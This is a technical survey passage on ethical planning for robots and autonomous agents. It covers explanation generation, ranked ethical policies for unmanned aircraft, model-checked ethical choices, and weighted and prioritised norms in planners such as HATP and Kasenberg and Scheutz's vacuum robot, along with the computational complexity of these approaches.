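To show that a plan fails the utilitarian test, a program has to find another plan that leads to a better state. The test therefore needs a second round of planning, even though the designer wanted to leave the planner alone. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. Checking a finished plan against temporal values is faster because it doesn't involve considering what the agent could have done instead.

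These are worst cases, and a short plan with few harmful facts may cause no difficulty. But a failed test shows only that the planner has to find a different plan.

### Explaining the verdicts

Users may also want to know why a plan failed. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that generates reasons from the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm tests. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is a *sufficient* reason for its failure. The robot would have to drop both to make the plan permissible, so the program lists the pair as the *necessary* reason.

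Users can also ask contrastive questions, such as why the robot left the lever alone instead of pulling it. The program then adds to the planning problem the requirements that the robot pull the lever and that the plan satisfy the principle the user has chosen. If no such plan exists, the program drops the principle, finds a plan in which the robot pulls the lever, and explains why that plan is impermissible.

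The planner therefore has to search for permissible plans, so Krarup and colleagues change the problem they give it. For deontology, they delete the bad actions. For utilitarianism, they try possible final states from highest to lowest utility. For the do-no-harm principle, they add a marker that records whether one of the robot's actions produced a bad fact. A plan may then end with a bad fact only if the robot didn't produce it.

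This version of the do-no-harm principle is simpler than the one from 2019. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan has it as an effect, so the test doesn't have to try combinations of removals. But the designer now has to decide in advance what each action causes. In Krarup and colleagues' trolley model, the one person's death is a direct effect of pulling the lever. In the 2019 model, the action only moves the lever, and the tram kills the person. Under the simpler test, pulling the lever in the 2019 model would not violate the principle.

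Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations in an online study. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the trolley problem and the robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Some explanations also covered not pulling the lever. The participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach various verdicts on the footbridge case, regardless of their own views.

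Participants who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than those who read the other two explanations. The comparison with deontology is the most informative because both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible, and only the reasons differed. The utilitarian group read that five saved lives are better than one, and the deontological group read that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad. The participants must therefore have used the reasons to predict the new verdict.

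Covering the alternative made no significant difference. Every participant received some explanation, so the study doesn't show how much better people predict with an explanation than with a bare verdict. It also used only one pair of dilemmas and no principle as complicated as double effect.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that ranks its available plans and chooses the most ethical one. Ranking is more useful than a test that can reject every plan when the agent has to act anyway, as an aircraft does when its brakes have failed. An ethical principle, written E*φ*, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬*φ*. An *ethical policy* is a finite set of principles, ordered by how unethical it is to violate each, with ties allowed.

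The same four researchers had published a prototype in 2013, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues observe that whether an action violates a principle depends on the context. An unmanned aircraft that moves ten metres to the left may endanger people when it is on the ground but not when it is in the air. Each rule therefore specifies a context, an outcome that violates a principle in that context, and a rank, with higher ranks for worse violations.

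The agent normally follows plans that its programmers have written and checked against the Rules of the Air, the legal rules for pilots. If it has no suitable plan, or if its plan has failed, it asks an external planner for alternatives. The planner labels each alternative with the principles that it might violate, and the agent compares them as follows:

1. The plan whose worst violation has the lower rank is more ethical.
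2. If the worst violations have the same rank, the plan with fewer violations of that rank is more ethical.
3. If there is still a tie, the agent compares the next rank down in the same way.

As with values sorted into priority levels, no number of minor violations can outweigh a single major one.

The researchers worked out three emergencies with the help of a retired fast-jet navigator and a private pilot:

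| Emergency | Option | Ranks of possible violations |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | turn left, over the runway lights | 2, 1 |
| | turn right, towards a member of staff | 3, 1 |
| | continue, towards a manned aircraft | 4 |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on | turn left, against the Rules of the Air | 2 |
| | make an emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 |
| | return to base | 4 |
| Fuel runs low | land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
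| | land in a field with people | 5, 2 |
| | land on an empty public road | 4, 2 |

When its brakes fail, the aircraft turns left. In the second emergency, an intruder aircraft keeps coming towards it even though it has already turned right, as the Rules of the Air require. The aircraft then turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the aircraft returns to base. When fuel runs low, it chooses the road over the field with power lines because the worst violation has rank 4 in both cases, but the field also involves a violation of rank 3.

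The ranking ignores how likely or extensive a violation is. A remote chance of hitting one person counts the same as near certainty of hitting fifty. With a single principle against harming people, the agent would rate pulling the lever, pushing the man and letting the five die as equally unethical. Lindner and colleagues also object that the approach seems deontological but judges plans by their consequences, and that it doesn't distinguish between causing harm and using harm as a means.

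### Rules for changing contexts

The 2013 prototype assumes that the aircraft is always in exactly one context, such as taxiing or landing, and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap, the ranking may be incomplete. Suppose one context ranks noise below property damage and the other ranks noise below delay. If both apply, the agent can't compare property damage with delay.

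In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a logical condition to each context and update the agent's values when that condition becomes true. For example, an energy-saving home could assign a utility of 1 to having the lights off, and a utility of −10 to poor visibility in the evening but 0 at night. Turning off the lights scores −9 in the evening, so the home leaves them on, but it scores 1 at night. If two contexts can apply at once, the designer must not give the same consequence different utilities in them. A model checker can test whether the agent's choices in every context respect the users' most important values.

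### What the model checker proved

The 2013 prototype runs in a framework that includes a model checker for agent programs. Dennis and colleagues used it on the head-on encounter and allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any time, so the checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. They proved four properties, one for each principle. For the principle against hitting objects on the ground, which has rank 3, the property is

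G(B *violates ground* → B *others violate ground or aircraft*),

where B means that the agent believes something. In words, whenever the agent chooses a plan that might hit something on the ground, it believes that every untried plan might hit either something on the ground or another aircraft. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

The four properties don't fully establish that the agent follows its own ranking. If turning left failed and the agent then made an emergency landing instead of returning to base, all four properties would still hold, because returning to base might also lead to a collision with another aircraft. But returning to base ranks higher, because an emergency landing might violate two further principles. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

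Even a complete proof would show only that the agent chose the best plan on its list, according to its ranking and its beliefs. The 2016 article says that its agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the external planner overlooks a person in the field, the agent may land there and still satisfy the property. The planner may also miss a harmless option. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the lists of options by hand, and every option for the aircraft with failed brakes puts something at risk. The proof doesn't show that any of them is acceptable, or that the aircraft should have been on the runway.

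The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. The code printed for the brake failure lists the four ranks in reverse, apparently by mistake. With those ranks, the agent would rank damage to its own airframe as the worst outcome and continue towards the manned aircraft. A model checker using the same ranks would confirm that this was the most ethical plan available. A less obvious discrepancy is in the text, where the general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the brake-failure case treats hitting airport hardware as worse than damaging the aircraft. The context may justify this, since broken runway lights could endanger other flights, but someone has to judge whether it does.

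Dennis and Fisher separate these questions in their 2024 paper. One kind of property is whether a program correctly implements its ethical theory. Their example is a robot that follows Asimov's laws and tries to intercept a person walking towards danger. The model checker went through all possible comparisons between two or three candidate actions and confirmed that the robot put itself at risk, against the third law, only if every alternative violated the first or second. Dennis and Fisher stress that this did not validate the choice of Asimov's laws.

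The other kind of property concerns whether the designers chose the right rules. To check this, they describe a scenario, decide what the right action would be, and test whether the program chooses it. For the smart home, the property was that it always evacuates people during a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. The double-effect reasoner applied its rules correctly and still failed to do this. Stakeholders who had approved the rules and the utilities could easily have missed the problem, because each number looked reasonable. Such tests work only for scenarios in which people agree on the right answer, so they can't settle whether the bystander should pull the lever.

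## Planning with weighted norms and values

The aircraft that Dennis and colleagues designed ranks emergency plans without regard to how likely or extensive a violation is. A planner can take both into account if the designer gives each rule a number. It then looks for the plan π with the lowest total cost:

cost(π) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(π)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and vᵢ(π) measures how badly the plan violates that rule. The measure could be 0 or 1, a number of time steps, or a probability. Changing the measure can change the verdict as easily as changing the weights can.

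### Penalties for bad manners

An early planner of this kind is HATP (Human Aware Task Planner), which researchers in Toulouse built for robots that share a task with a person. As Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, explain, HATP breaks a task down into subtasks until only single actions remain, and it assigns each action to the robot or the person. Every action has a cost that reflects how difficult it is and how much the partner dislikes it. Every social rule has a penalty. A plan's score is the sum of its action costs and the penalties for the rules it violates, and a lower score is better. Both numbers can depend on the context. There are six kinds of social rule:

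| Kind of rule | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Undesirable state | The robot holds food and a cleaning product at the same time |
| Undesirable sequence | The robot puts an object down and the person picks it up straight afterwards |
| Bad decomposition | The robot puts an object inside a piece of furniture when it could put it on top |
| Effort balancing | One partner does nearly all the work |
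| Control of intricacy | The partners have to wait for each other too often |
| Legibility | The outline of the plan is too complicated for the person to follow |

The last three rules concern the whole plan and can be met to different degrees, so they are awkward to write as temporal formulas. Grandi and colleagues, who rank values instead of weighting them, acknowledge that their system is less suited to such values.

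In the published example, Bob is on the sofa and wants a drink. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on the table. SHOP2, an established planner, had the action costs but no social penalties. In its best plan after 30 seconds, Bob and the robot repeatedly waited for each other, and the robot put the bottle on the sofa for Bob to pick up. HATP searched all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds and produced a plan in which Bob gets the glass and the robot does almost everything needed to bring the bottle. The comparison is only an illustration, because the planners differ in more than the penalties and Montreuil and colleagues were still developing HATP's evaluation of social constraints. Alili, Alami and Montreuil later tried HATP on a real robot with a human partner (*A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot*, 2009).

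Because penalties and action costs are added together, a robot may be rude when being polite takes more effort. Suppose the penalty for making Bob pick up the bottle is 4. If the action cost of handing it to him is 5 higher than that of putting it down, the robot puts it down. This trade-off may be acceptable for table manners, but it would also apply to a rule against injuring Bob.

### Hard and soft clauses

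A designer can protect some requirements by keeping them out of the sum. Juma, Hsu and McIlraith (2011), in *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, do this by translating a whole planning problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, the optimisation problem that Engesser and Ciabattoni use for single decisions. The starting state, the goal and the effects of actions become *hard* logical clauses, which every solution must satisfy. Preferences become *soft* clauses with weights, and the solver maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies.

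The weights come from a formula in PDDL3, the version of the standard planning language that allows preferences. In one example, the penalty is 10 for missing a delivery time and 5 for missing a preferred location, so a plan that misses both has a penalty of 15. Many solvers also require a weight for each hard clause, which by convention is larger than all the soft weights together. Weights can reproduce a strict ranking in the same way, if each weight is larger than all the lower-ranked weights together.

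The translation needs a fixed number of time steps, so the program tries one length after another. Suppose the household robot has a hard goal of bringing in the parcel and a soft preference, with weight 5, that the door be shut at the end. With two steps, the best plan is *open, fetch*, which leaves the door open and incurs a penalty of 5. With three steps, *open, fetch, close* incurs no penalty. A program that stops at the first length with a solution returns the worse plan. Juma and colleagues prove that if the program tries every length up to *k*, it finds the best plan of at most *k* steps, but a longer plan may still be better.

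On four sets of competition problems, their planner was faster than an earlier MaxSAT planner, in some cases by a factor of ten. Its plans were about as good as those of two leading planners that use heuristic search, but it solved fewer problems. None of the preferences was ethical. They all concerned the final state, so the planner would fail to detect temporary harm, as Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test does.

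### Programs with a running total

The final state is not enough for rules about what happens along the way. Majer and Sedlár, in *Weighted Programs and Ethical Planning*, propose checking every state. They describe planning as a program that can choose between actions, and after every instruction they insert an *ethical test*. For the parcel robot, the test could be:

- if *ajar*, then add 1;
- if *broken*, then add 50.

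The plan *open, fetch, close* has a total penalty of 2, because the door is open after the first two actions. But penalizing every state can have side effects. If a robot breaks a vase in the first step of a ten-step plan, *broken* stays true and adds 500 to the total, whereas breaking it in the last step adds only 50. A robot that couldn't avoid breaking the vase would therefore delay it as long as possible. The designer could prevent this by penalizing a proposition that is true only at the moment the vase breaks.

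Majer and Sedlár let the designer choose how weights combine, provided the weights form a semiring, an algebraic structure with one operation for combining weights along a run and another for choosing between runs. For ordinary penalties, the first operation is addition and the second takes the minimum. If the designer replaces addition with the maximum, a run's weight is that of its worst violation, and small violations no longer add up.

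The value of a program is the weight of its best run. This is appropriate if the agent makes every choice in the program. If some choices instead depended on the weather, the calculation would treat the weather as always favorable to the robot. Handling chance requires probabilities, which the next planner includes.

### Keep or suspend

The robot vacuum cleaner of Kasenberg and Scheutz has up to four norms, each with a weight and an LTL formula:

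| | Norm | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| N2 | Do not get damaged | 200 |
| N3 | Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |
| N4 | Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |

An existing method joins all the formulas with "and", then finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the result. It fails here because a person keeps making messes. The probability that the rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does, so a diligent robot scores no better than one that never moves.

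Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm temporarily, at a penalty. They first translate each formula into a *deterministic Rabin automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite history one moment at a time. The automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, (Fin, Inf). It accepts a history if, for at least one pair, the run visits Fin only finitely often and Inf infinitely often. Two states are enough for N1. The automaton stays in *intact* as long as the rooms are clean and moves permanently to *failed* at the first mess. With Fin = {*failed*} and Inf = {*intact*}, it accepts exactly the histories in which the rooms are always clean.

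At each time step, the robot now chooses a physical action and whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A robot facing a dirty floor can therefore suspend N1 at a penalty of 1 point per step, keep its automaton in *intact* and return to full compliance once it has cleaned up.

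Later violations cost less. A suspension at time *t* costs *w* · γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is 0.99 in all the tests. The planner works as follows:

1. Combine the MDP with the automata into a *product MDP*. Each of its states records the physical situation and the current state of every automaton, and each of its actions consists of a physical action and a keep-or-suspend choice for every norm.
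2. Find the *accepting end components*. These are sets of states in which the robot can remain forever while all the automata accept.
3. Compute the lowest expected cost V(s) of each state, first inside these components and then for the states that lead to them. The calculation repeats the update V(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)], where c(s, a) is the total weight of the norms that a suspends.
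4. In each state, allow only the actions that achieve this lowest cost.

If the robot takes only the lowest-cost actions, it might never reach a state that an automaton requires it to visit infinitely often. The robot could prevent this by occasionally choosing a random action from the component. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz discard the higher-cost actions and then search for end components again, which solved the problem in every domain they tried.

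The planner does all this before the robot starts. The robot can't know when the person will make a mess, so after each step it reconsiders which norms to count as suspended at each earlier moment. It picks the interpretation with the lowest combined past and future cost.

If several actions tie for the lowest violation penalty, another algorithm can choose among them to pursue the robot's goals. Progress toward those goals therefore can't offset a violation, whereas saved effort can in HATP.

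For a norm of the form G¬*p*, this method simply adds a penalty of *w* for every step at which *p* is true. An ordinary MDP with penalties would produce the same behaviour for N1, N2 and N3. The automata become useful when compliance depends on earlier events, as in a duty to ask before acting. They add no penalty for delay if the duty has no deadline. If N1 said only that the robot must eventually clean up each mess, a robot that cleaned after a thousand steps would receive the same penalty as one that cleaned at once.

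### Puddle, glass and phone call

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulated two-room home with a robot and a person. At each step, the person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the robot's battery, and docking recharges it.

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. If it let its battery run out, it could never clean again, and a permanently dirty home carries a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. It therefore vacuums as long as it can and then docks, suspending the norm briefly rather than forever.

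The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms:

| Scenario | Option | Cost | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle (N1, N2) | wait three steps for it to evaporate | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 | wait |
| | vacuum it | 200 | |
| Broken glass (N1–N3) | leave it for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 | |
| | vacuum it | 200 | vacuum |
| Phone call (N1–N4) | warn the person and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96 | warn |
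| | vacuum it | 200 | |

The puddle would damage the robot but is harmless to people. The figure of 200 covers a single step of damage. If vacuuming took three steps and each counted as damage, the figure would be 200 × 2.9701 = 594.02, so the robot would have even more reason to wait. While it waits, the robot cleans up any messes in the other room.

The broken glass damages the robot and injures the person each time they enter the room. The robot can't warn anyone in this scenario, so it lets itself be damaged instead. The 5,001 is the penalty for ignoring the glass for just one step, and ignoring it for longer would increase the penalty.

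In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. Getting there takes one step, and the person is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The interruption therefore has an expected penalty of only 3.96. The other 100 points are for the glass, which stays on the floor forever. The robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass, since a person who knows about it can step around it.

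### Testing the weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the robot's behaviour as reasonable in all four scenarios. All four use the same weights, so they don't show how far the behaviour depends on the exact numbers. In the puddle scenario, the weight of the cleaning norm could rise from 1 to 67 and waiting would still carry a smaller penalty than vacuuming, because 67 × 2.9701 is slightly less than 200.

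The decision in the phone call scenario is much more sensitive to changes in weight. If the cleaning norm has weight *w*, the penalty for warning the person is 3.96 + 100*w*, which exceeds 200 once *w* is above about 1.96. Doubling the weight of cleanliness would therefore make the robot damage itself to pick up the glass. The weight of the interruption could rise from 5 to 126 without changing the decision, even though the interruption seems to be what the scenario is about.

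A small risk of injury would also reverse the choice. The sum of 103.96 leaves out the chance that the person steps on the glass before the warning takes effect. The two options differ by 96.04 points, which a chance of injury of about 0.24 per cent would cancel, since 40,000 × 0.0024 = 96.

Minor violations can also add up to more than a serious one. Suspending the interruption norm forever carries a total penalty of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, which is more than the 200 for one instance of damage. The total passes 200 after 51 consecutive steps, so a robot that would otherwise have to keep talking over people for that long would damage itself instead. This may surprise someone who assumes that a norm weighted 200 belongs to a higher class than one weighted 5. The total penalty for violating the cleaning norm can never exceed 100, so that norm alone never justifies damage to the robot.

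Even with a weight of 40,000 on injuries, an injury risk below 0.5 per cent carries a smaller penalty than certain damage to the robot, because 200/40,000 is 0.005. Suppose somebody else will sweep up the glass in one step's time, and the chance that the person walks in before then is 0.4 per cent. The penalty for leaving the glass is 1 + 160 = 161, so the robot leaves it. For a lasting hazard the threshold is much lower, because the risk recurs at every step. With a constant risk *p* per step, the penalty for leaving the glass forever is 100 + 4,000,000*p*, which is less than 200 only if *p* is below 1 in 40,000.

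A robot that accepted no risk to people could hardly move around a home, so accepting small risks is not a mistake in itself. But the designer has chosen a level of acceptable risk by picking two weights, perhaps without noticing. If that level should be 1 in 10,000 for a single exposure, the injury norm needs a weight of 2,000,000.

The wording of the norms also affects the penalty. N3 covers everybody in the home. If the planner treats it as one norm, injuring two people in the same step carries a penalty of 40,000, the same as injuring one. With a separate norm for each person, the penalty is 80,000.

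N1 has a similar defect. Once the robot has decided to leave the glass, the home is never completely clean, so the robot is penalized 1 point per step whatever else it does and no longer has any reason to clean up other messes. The defect doesn't show in the simulated phone-call scenario because the person makes no new messes there. Giving each room its own cleaning norm would restore the reason to clean the other room.

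### Discounting future violations

The discount factor keeps the totals finite. Without it, a home that stayed dirty forever and one that was dirty every other day would both have an infinite cost, and the planner couldn't compare them. It also affects moral decisions, even when the norms and weights stay the same. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass forever would cost 200 instead of 100. Warning the person would then cost 203.98 in total, and the robot would vacuum up the glass.

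Discounting also gives distant injuries little weight. An injury that is certain to happen in 528 steps has a discounted penalty of 40,000 × 0.99⁵²⁸, or about 198, which is less than the penalty for damage to the robot now. This isn't a problem if the robot can still prevent the injury later, because the penalty rises towards 40,000 as the injury approaches. It is dangerous when only an immediate sacrifice would help.

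Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and they consider two alternatives to discounting them. The planner could look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but then it would ignore everything after that point. It could also minimise the average cost per step over an infinite run, but then temporary violations would not matter, since a single injury adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a combination of methods may work better but don't develop one.

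For a robot whose tasks end, a finite plan avoids the problem because the planner can add up the violations without discounting them, as in the weighted program for the parcel robot. The planner then needs another way to account for what the robot leaves behind after the last step, such as glass on the floor.

### The number of norms

The product MDP grows quickly with the number of norms. If the home has |S| physical states and the automata have |Q₁|, …, |Qₙ| states, the product can have |S| × |Q₁| × … × |Qₙ| states. Each physical action also has 2ⁿ versions, one for every combination of norms kept and suspended. Four norms give 16 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method soon becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. They propose looking for heuristics that pick out the norms likely to be relevant in a given situation.

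This limits the repairs described above. In a home with ten rooms, giving each room its own cleaning norm raises the number of norms from 4 to 13 and the number of combinations from 16 to 8,192. Norms of the form G¬*p* don't need automata, so a designer could turn them into ordinary penalties and use automata only for norms that depend on earlier events. The planner also requires the exact probability of every outcome, which a robot in a real home rarely has.

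### Where the weights come from

If the sum includes only norm violations, only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying all four of the vacuum cleaner's weights by ten would change nothing. One injury counts as much as 200 instances of damage, 8,000 interruptions or 40,000 steps with a dirty floor. In HATP, the absolute size of the weights matters too, because the planner trades off the penalties against effort.

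Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the four weights by hand and give no derivation for them. Their first, more cautious proposal ranked the norms by priority and used weights only to settle conflicts between norms of equal rank. The planner they built uses weights throughout, and they leave ranking to later work.

They also suggest that an agent could learn norms from instructions or from watching others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, study the second possibility in a simulated world where agents collect apples and have to keep a river clean. A newcomer assumes that the others mostly follow the same norms. When it sees them forgo apples that they could easily take, it becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking them. It then subtracts the expected cost of violations from its reward:

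R′ = R − Σ P(N | h) · Σ C(ν) · ν(h)

The first sum is over the possible sets of norms N, and P(N | h) is the agent's confidence in a set after the history h. The second is over the norms ν in that set, where ν(h) is 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent learns P, but the designer supplies the cost C(ν). The agent can therefore learn which norms exist by watching other agents comply, but not how bad it is to break them. To learn the costs by observation too, it would have to see what others do when norms conflict.

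Even this agent doesn't weigh obligations against rewards or against each other. When an obligation comes into force, the agent stops collecting rewards and plans to fulfil it. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. If several obligations are in force, the agent deals with them in the order they arose, so a trivial duty can delay an urgent one, which weighting the obligations would prevent.

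A designer who must choose weights by hand can at least test the decisions those weights imply. Few people have an opinion on whether an injury should have a weight of 40,000 or 50,000, but many could say whether a robot should accept a 0.4 per cent risk of injuring someone to avoid damage to itself. If their answers fit no single set of weights, adding up weighted violations is the wrong model of their views.

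### Agents that still add values up

Some later planners start from priorities but still compute a total. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li et al., 2023) lets users state which temporal goals matter more. Its program translates these preferences into a weighted automaton, then looks for the policy with the lowest expected *dissatisfaction score*.

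Agents that use language models haven't abandoned the sum either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, present ValuePlanner, a household agent that decides for itself what to do when nobody has given it a task. It has seven values, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including hedonism, achievement and the security of its surroundings. A vector **w** gives the importance of each value and represents the agent's personality. The agent tries to maximise

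ΔV = Σ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ,

where Δ**V**ₜ lists how much each value gains at step *t*. For example, suppose security has weight 2 and hedonism has weight 1. A plan that gains 3 units of security scores 6, and one that gains 7 units of hedonism scores 7. The agent should then choose pleasure, although it cares twice as much about security.

The language model proposes subgoals meant to yield a high total, then criticises the proposal in response to a second prompt. This isn't an exact optimisation. Fast Downward, a classical planner, then looks for actions that achieve each subgoal. If it proves that no such actions exist, the language model has to revise the subgoal. This step doesn't check whether the language model judged the values correctly.

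Zhang and colleagues noticed that such an agent could raise its total by cleaning the same table repeatedly, so their evaluator gives less credit for similar actions unless they change different things. This limits how much repeated small gains can add up, but different small gains can still outweigh a large loss. The values also concern only the agent's own life. Its simulated home contains no other people, so Zhang and colleagues merged care for others and obedience to rules into a single value, stewardship of the home. If the simulation included other people, a designer would have to add values for their safety and decide how much comfort or achievement could offset an injury.

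## Planning with ranked values in temporal logic

A designer who can't put a number on an injury may still be sure it is worse than any amount of annoyance. Grandi and colleagues base their planner on such judgements. They write values as LTLf formulas and sort them into priority levels, and a lower level matters only if two plans tie on all the higher ones. The planner is so far only theoretical, and they leave tests on robots to later work.

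### The blood-delivery robot

Their main example is the hospital robot with the air-horn. It carries blood between storage areas and sometimes to surgeries, and somebody is standing in its way. Besides *skip*, which changes nothing, it has three actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| *ask* | clears the way and makes *delayed* true |
| *horn* | clears the way and makes *annoyed* true; near an operating theatre, it also makes *dangerous* true |
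| *move* | makes *destination* true if nobody is in the way |

The robot has two values, G¬dangerous and G¬annoyed. It also has two goals: to reach its destination, and to reach it without delay. Far from the operating theatre, the obvious plans compare as follows:

| Plan | G¬dangerous | G¬annoyed | F destination | F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ask, move* | yes | yes | yes | no |
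| *horn, move* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *skip* | yes | yes | no | no |

No plan satisfies all four formulas, so if we count the goals as values, the robot faces a moral conflict. This conflict depends on the starting state, and it disappears if the corridor is empty. Grandi and colleagues call a conflict *physical* if it arises from every starting state, given what the robot's actions do. For example, if the designer wanted the robot to clear a blocked corridor at some point without delaying or annoying anyone, the robot would fail from any starting state, because *ask* always causes a delay and *horn* always annoys. A *logical* conflict, such as G¬annoyed together with F annoyed, arises whatever the actions do. The designer may be able to remove a physical conflict by giving the robot a new action, such as a polite beep, but can remove a logical one only by changing the values.

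### Giving up as little as possible

An agent in a moral conflict has to give up some of its values. Grandi and colleagues call a set of values that some plan satisfies in full a *contraction* of the original set. The values that any plan satisfies form a contraction, so even *skip* has one. To exclude such plans, they define two kinds of minimal contraction. A contraction is minimal by inclusion if no plan satisfies all of its values and at least one more, and minimal by number if no plan satisfies more values.

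The plan *skip* fails both tests because *ask, move* satisfies the same two formulas and also reaches the destination. But *ask, move* and *horn, move* each satisfy three formulas and pass both tests, so minimality doesn't determine which is better. The same happens if a robot must either kill somebody or leave a door open, since each option gives up exactly one value.

The designer therefore supplies a **value base**, a list of sets (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ) in which Ω₁ contains the most important values. The planner can compare two plans in either of two ways:

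- In the **qualitative** ordering, it finds the first level at which the plans satisfy different sets of values. One plan is better if its set at that level contains all of the other's and more.
- In the **quantitative** ordering, it finds the first level at which the plans satisfy different numbers of values. The plan with the higher number is better.

Suppose a level contains the values A, B and C, and one plan satisfies only A while another satisfies B and C. The quantitative ordering ranks the second plan higher. In the qualitative ordering the two are incomparable, because neither plan's set of satisfied values contains the other's. Lower levels are compared only if the plans are exactly equal at every higher level, so the plans stay incomparable even if the first violates every lower value and the second violates none.

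Counting avoids this but treats all the values in a level as equally important. It also makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the values. If A is "do not annoy anybody", splitting it into separate values for patients, visitors and staff would give the first plan three points and reverse the result.

### Morality levels

Goals need a place in the ranking too. Grandi and colleagues give the agent a *degree of morality* μ, which is the position at which the planner inserts the goals into the value base. The lower the number, the more important the goals. The blood-delivery robot has two levels of values, so μ can be 1, 2 or 3:

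| μ | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | danger, annoyance, goals | *ask* | *ask* |
| 2 | danger, goals, annoyance | *horn* | *ask* |
| 1 | goals, danger, annoyance | *horn* | *horn* |

With μ = 3 and the theatre far away, neither plan is dangerous, so they tie on the first level. *Ask, move* wins on the second because it annoys nobody. For an urgent delivery, someone could set μ to 2. This puts the goals on the second level, where *horn, move* satisfies both and *ask, move* only one, so the robot sounds its horn. Near the theatre, sounding the horn violates G¬dangerous, so *horn, move* loses on the first level, before the goals are compared. With μ = 1, the robot would sound its horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues restrict this robot to μ = 2 or 3. Doing nothing loses to *ask, move* at every setting, so the goals prevent idleness even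 when ranked last.

The planner can explain each choice by naming the level that decided it. If a nurse asks why the robot didn't use its horn, the answer is that the plans with and without the horn were equally safe, but the horn would have annoyed someone.

But the goals move up and down together. If the robot also had the goal of saving battery power, an urgent delivery would raise that goal above annoyance as well. The model also causes a problem for a robot that works all day, because no action makes *annoyed* false again. Suppose the robot sounds its horn during an urgent delivery, returns to μ = 3 and plans the next delivery from its current state. Since *annoyed* is already true, every plan violates G¬annoyed, and all plans tie at the second level. The choice then depends on the goals, which favour using the horn. After a single blast, the robot would sound its horn at everyone who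 got in its way, except near the theatre. The designer has to reset *annoyed* between deliveries, or replace it with a proposition that is true only at the moment of the blast.

### How hard the planning is

Comparing two finished plans is easy. A program simulates each plan and evaluates the values on the two histories. It can use a table with a row for each part of a formula and a column for each moment, filling in the shortest parts first. For a plan of 100 steps and a formula with 20 parts, the table has 101 × 20 = 2,020 entries. A program that didn't store these results, and re-evaluated nested "until" formulas from scratch at every moment, could take exponentially long.

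Detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian test of Lindner and colleagues. The proof has two parts:

1. Conflict detection is at least as hard as classical planning. Take any classical planning problem with goal *g* and make F*g* the only value. The agent faces a moral conflict exactly when the planning problem has no solution, and Tom Bylander had shown in 1994 that deciding this is PSPACE-complete.
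2. It is also no harder. A program can join all the values with "and" and search for a plan that satisfies the result. At each step, it needs to remember only the current state and what the formula still requires. It doesn't have to store the plan, which may be exponentially long.

Testing whether a plan is non-dominated, meaning that no plan of at most *k* steps is strictly better, is also PSPACE-complete. To prove hardness, Grandi and colleagues start from a planning problem with a limit of *k* steps and a plan that misses the goal. A better plan exists exactly if the goal is reachable within the limit. The test is in PSPACE because a program can go through the plans one at a time and compare each with the original, keeping only two in memory. If *k* is so large that a single plan doesn't fit in memory, the program has to search step by step instead.

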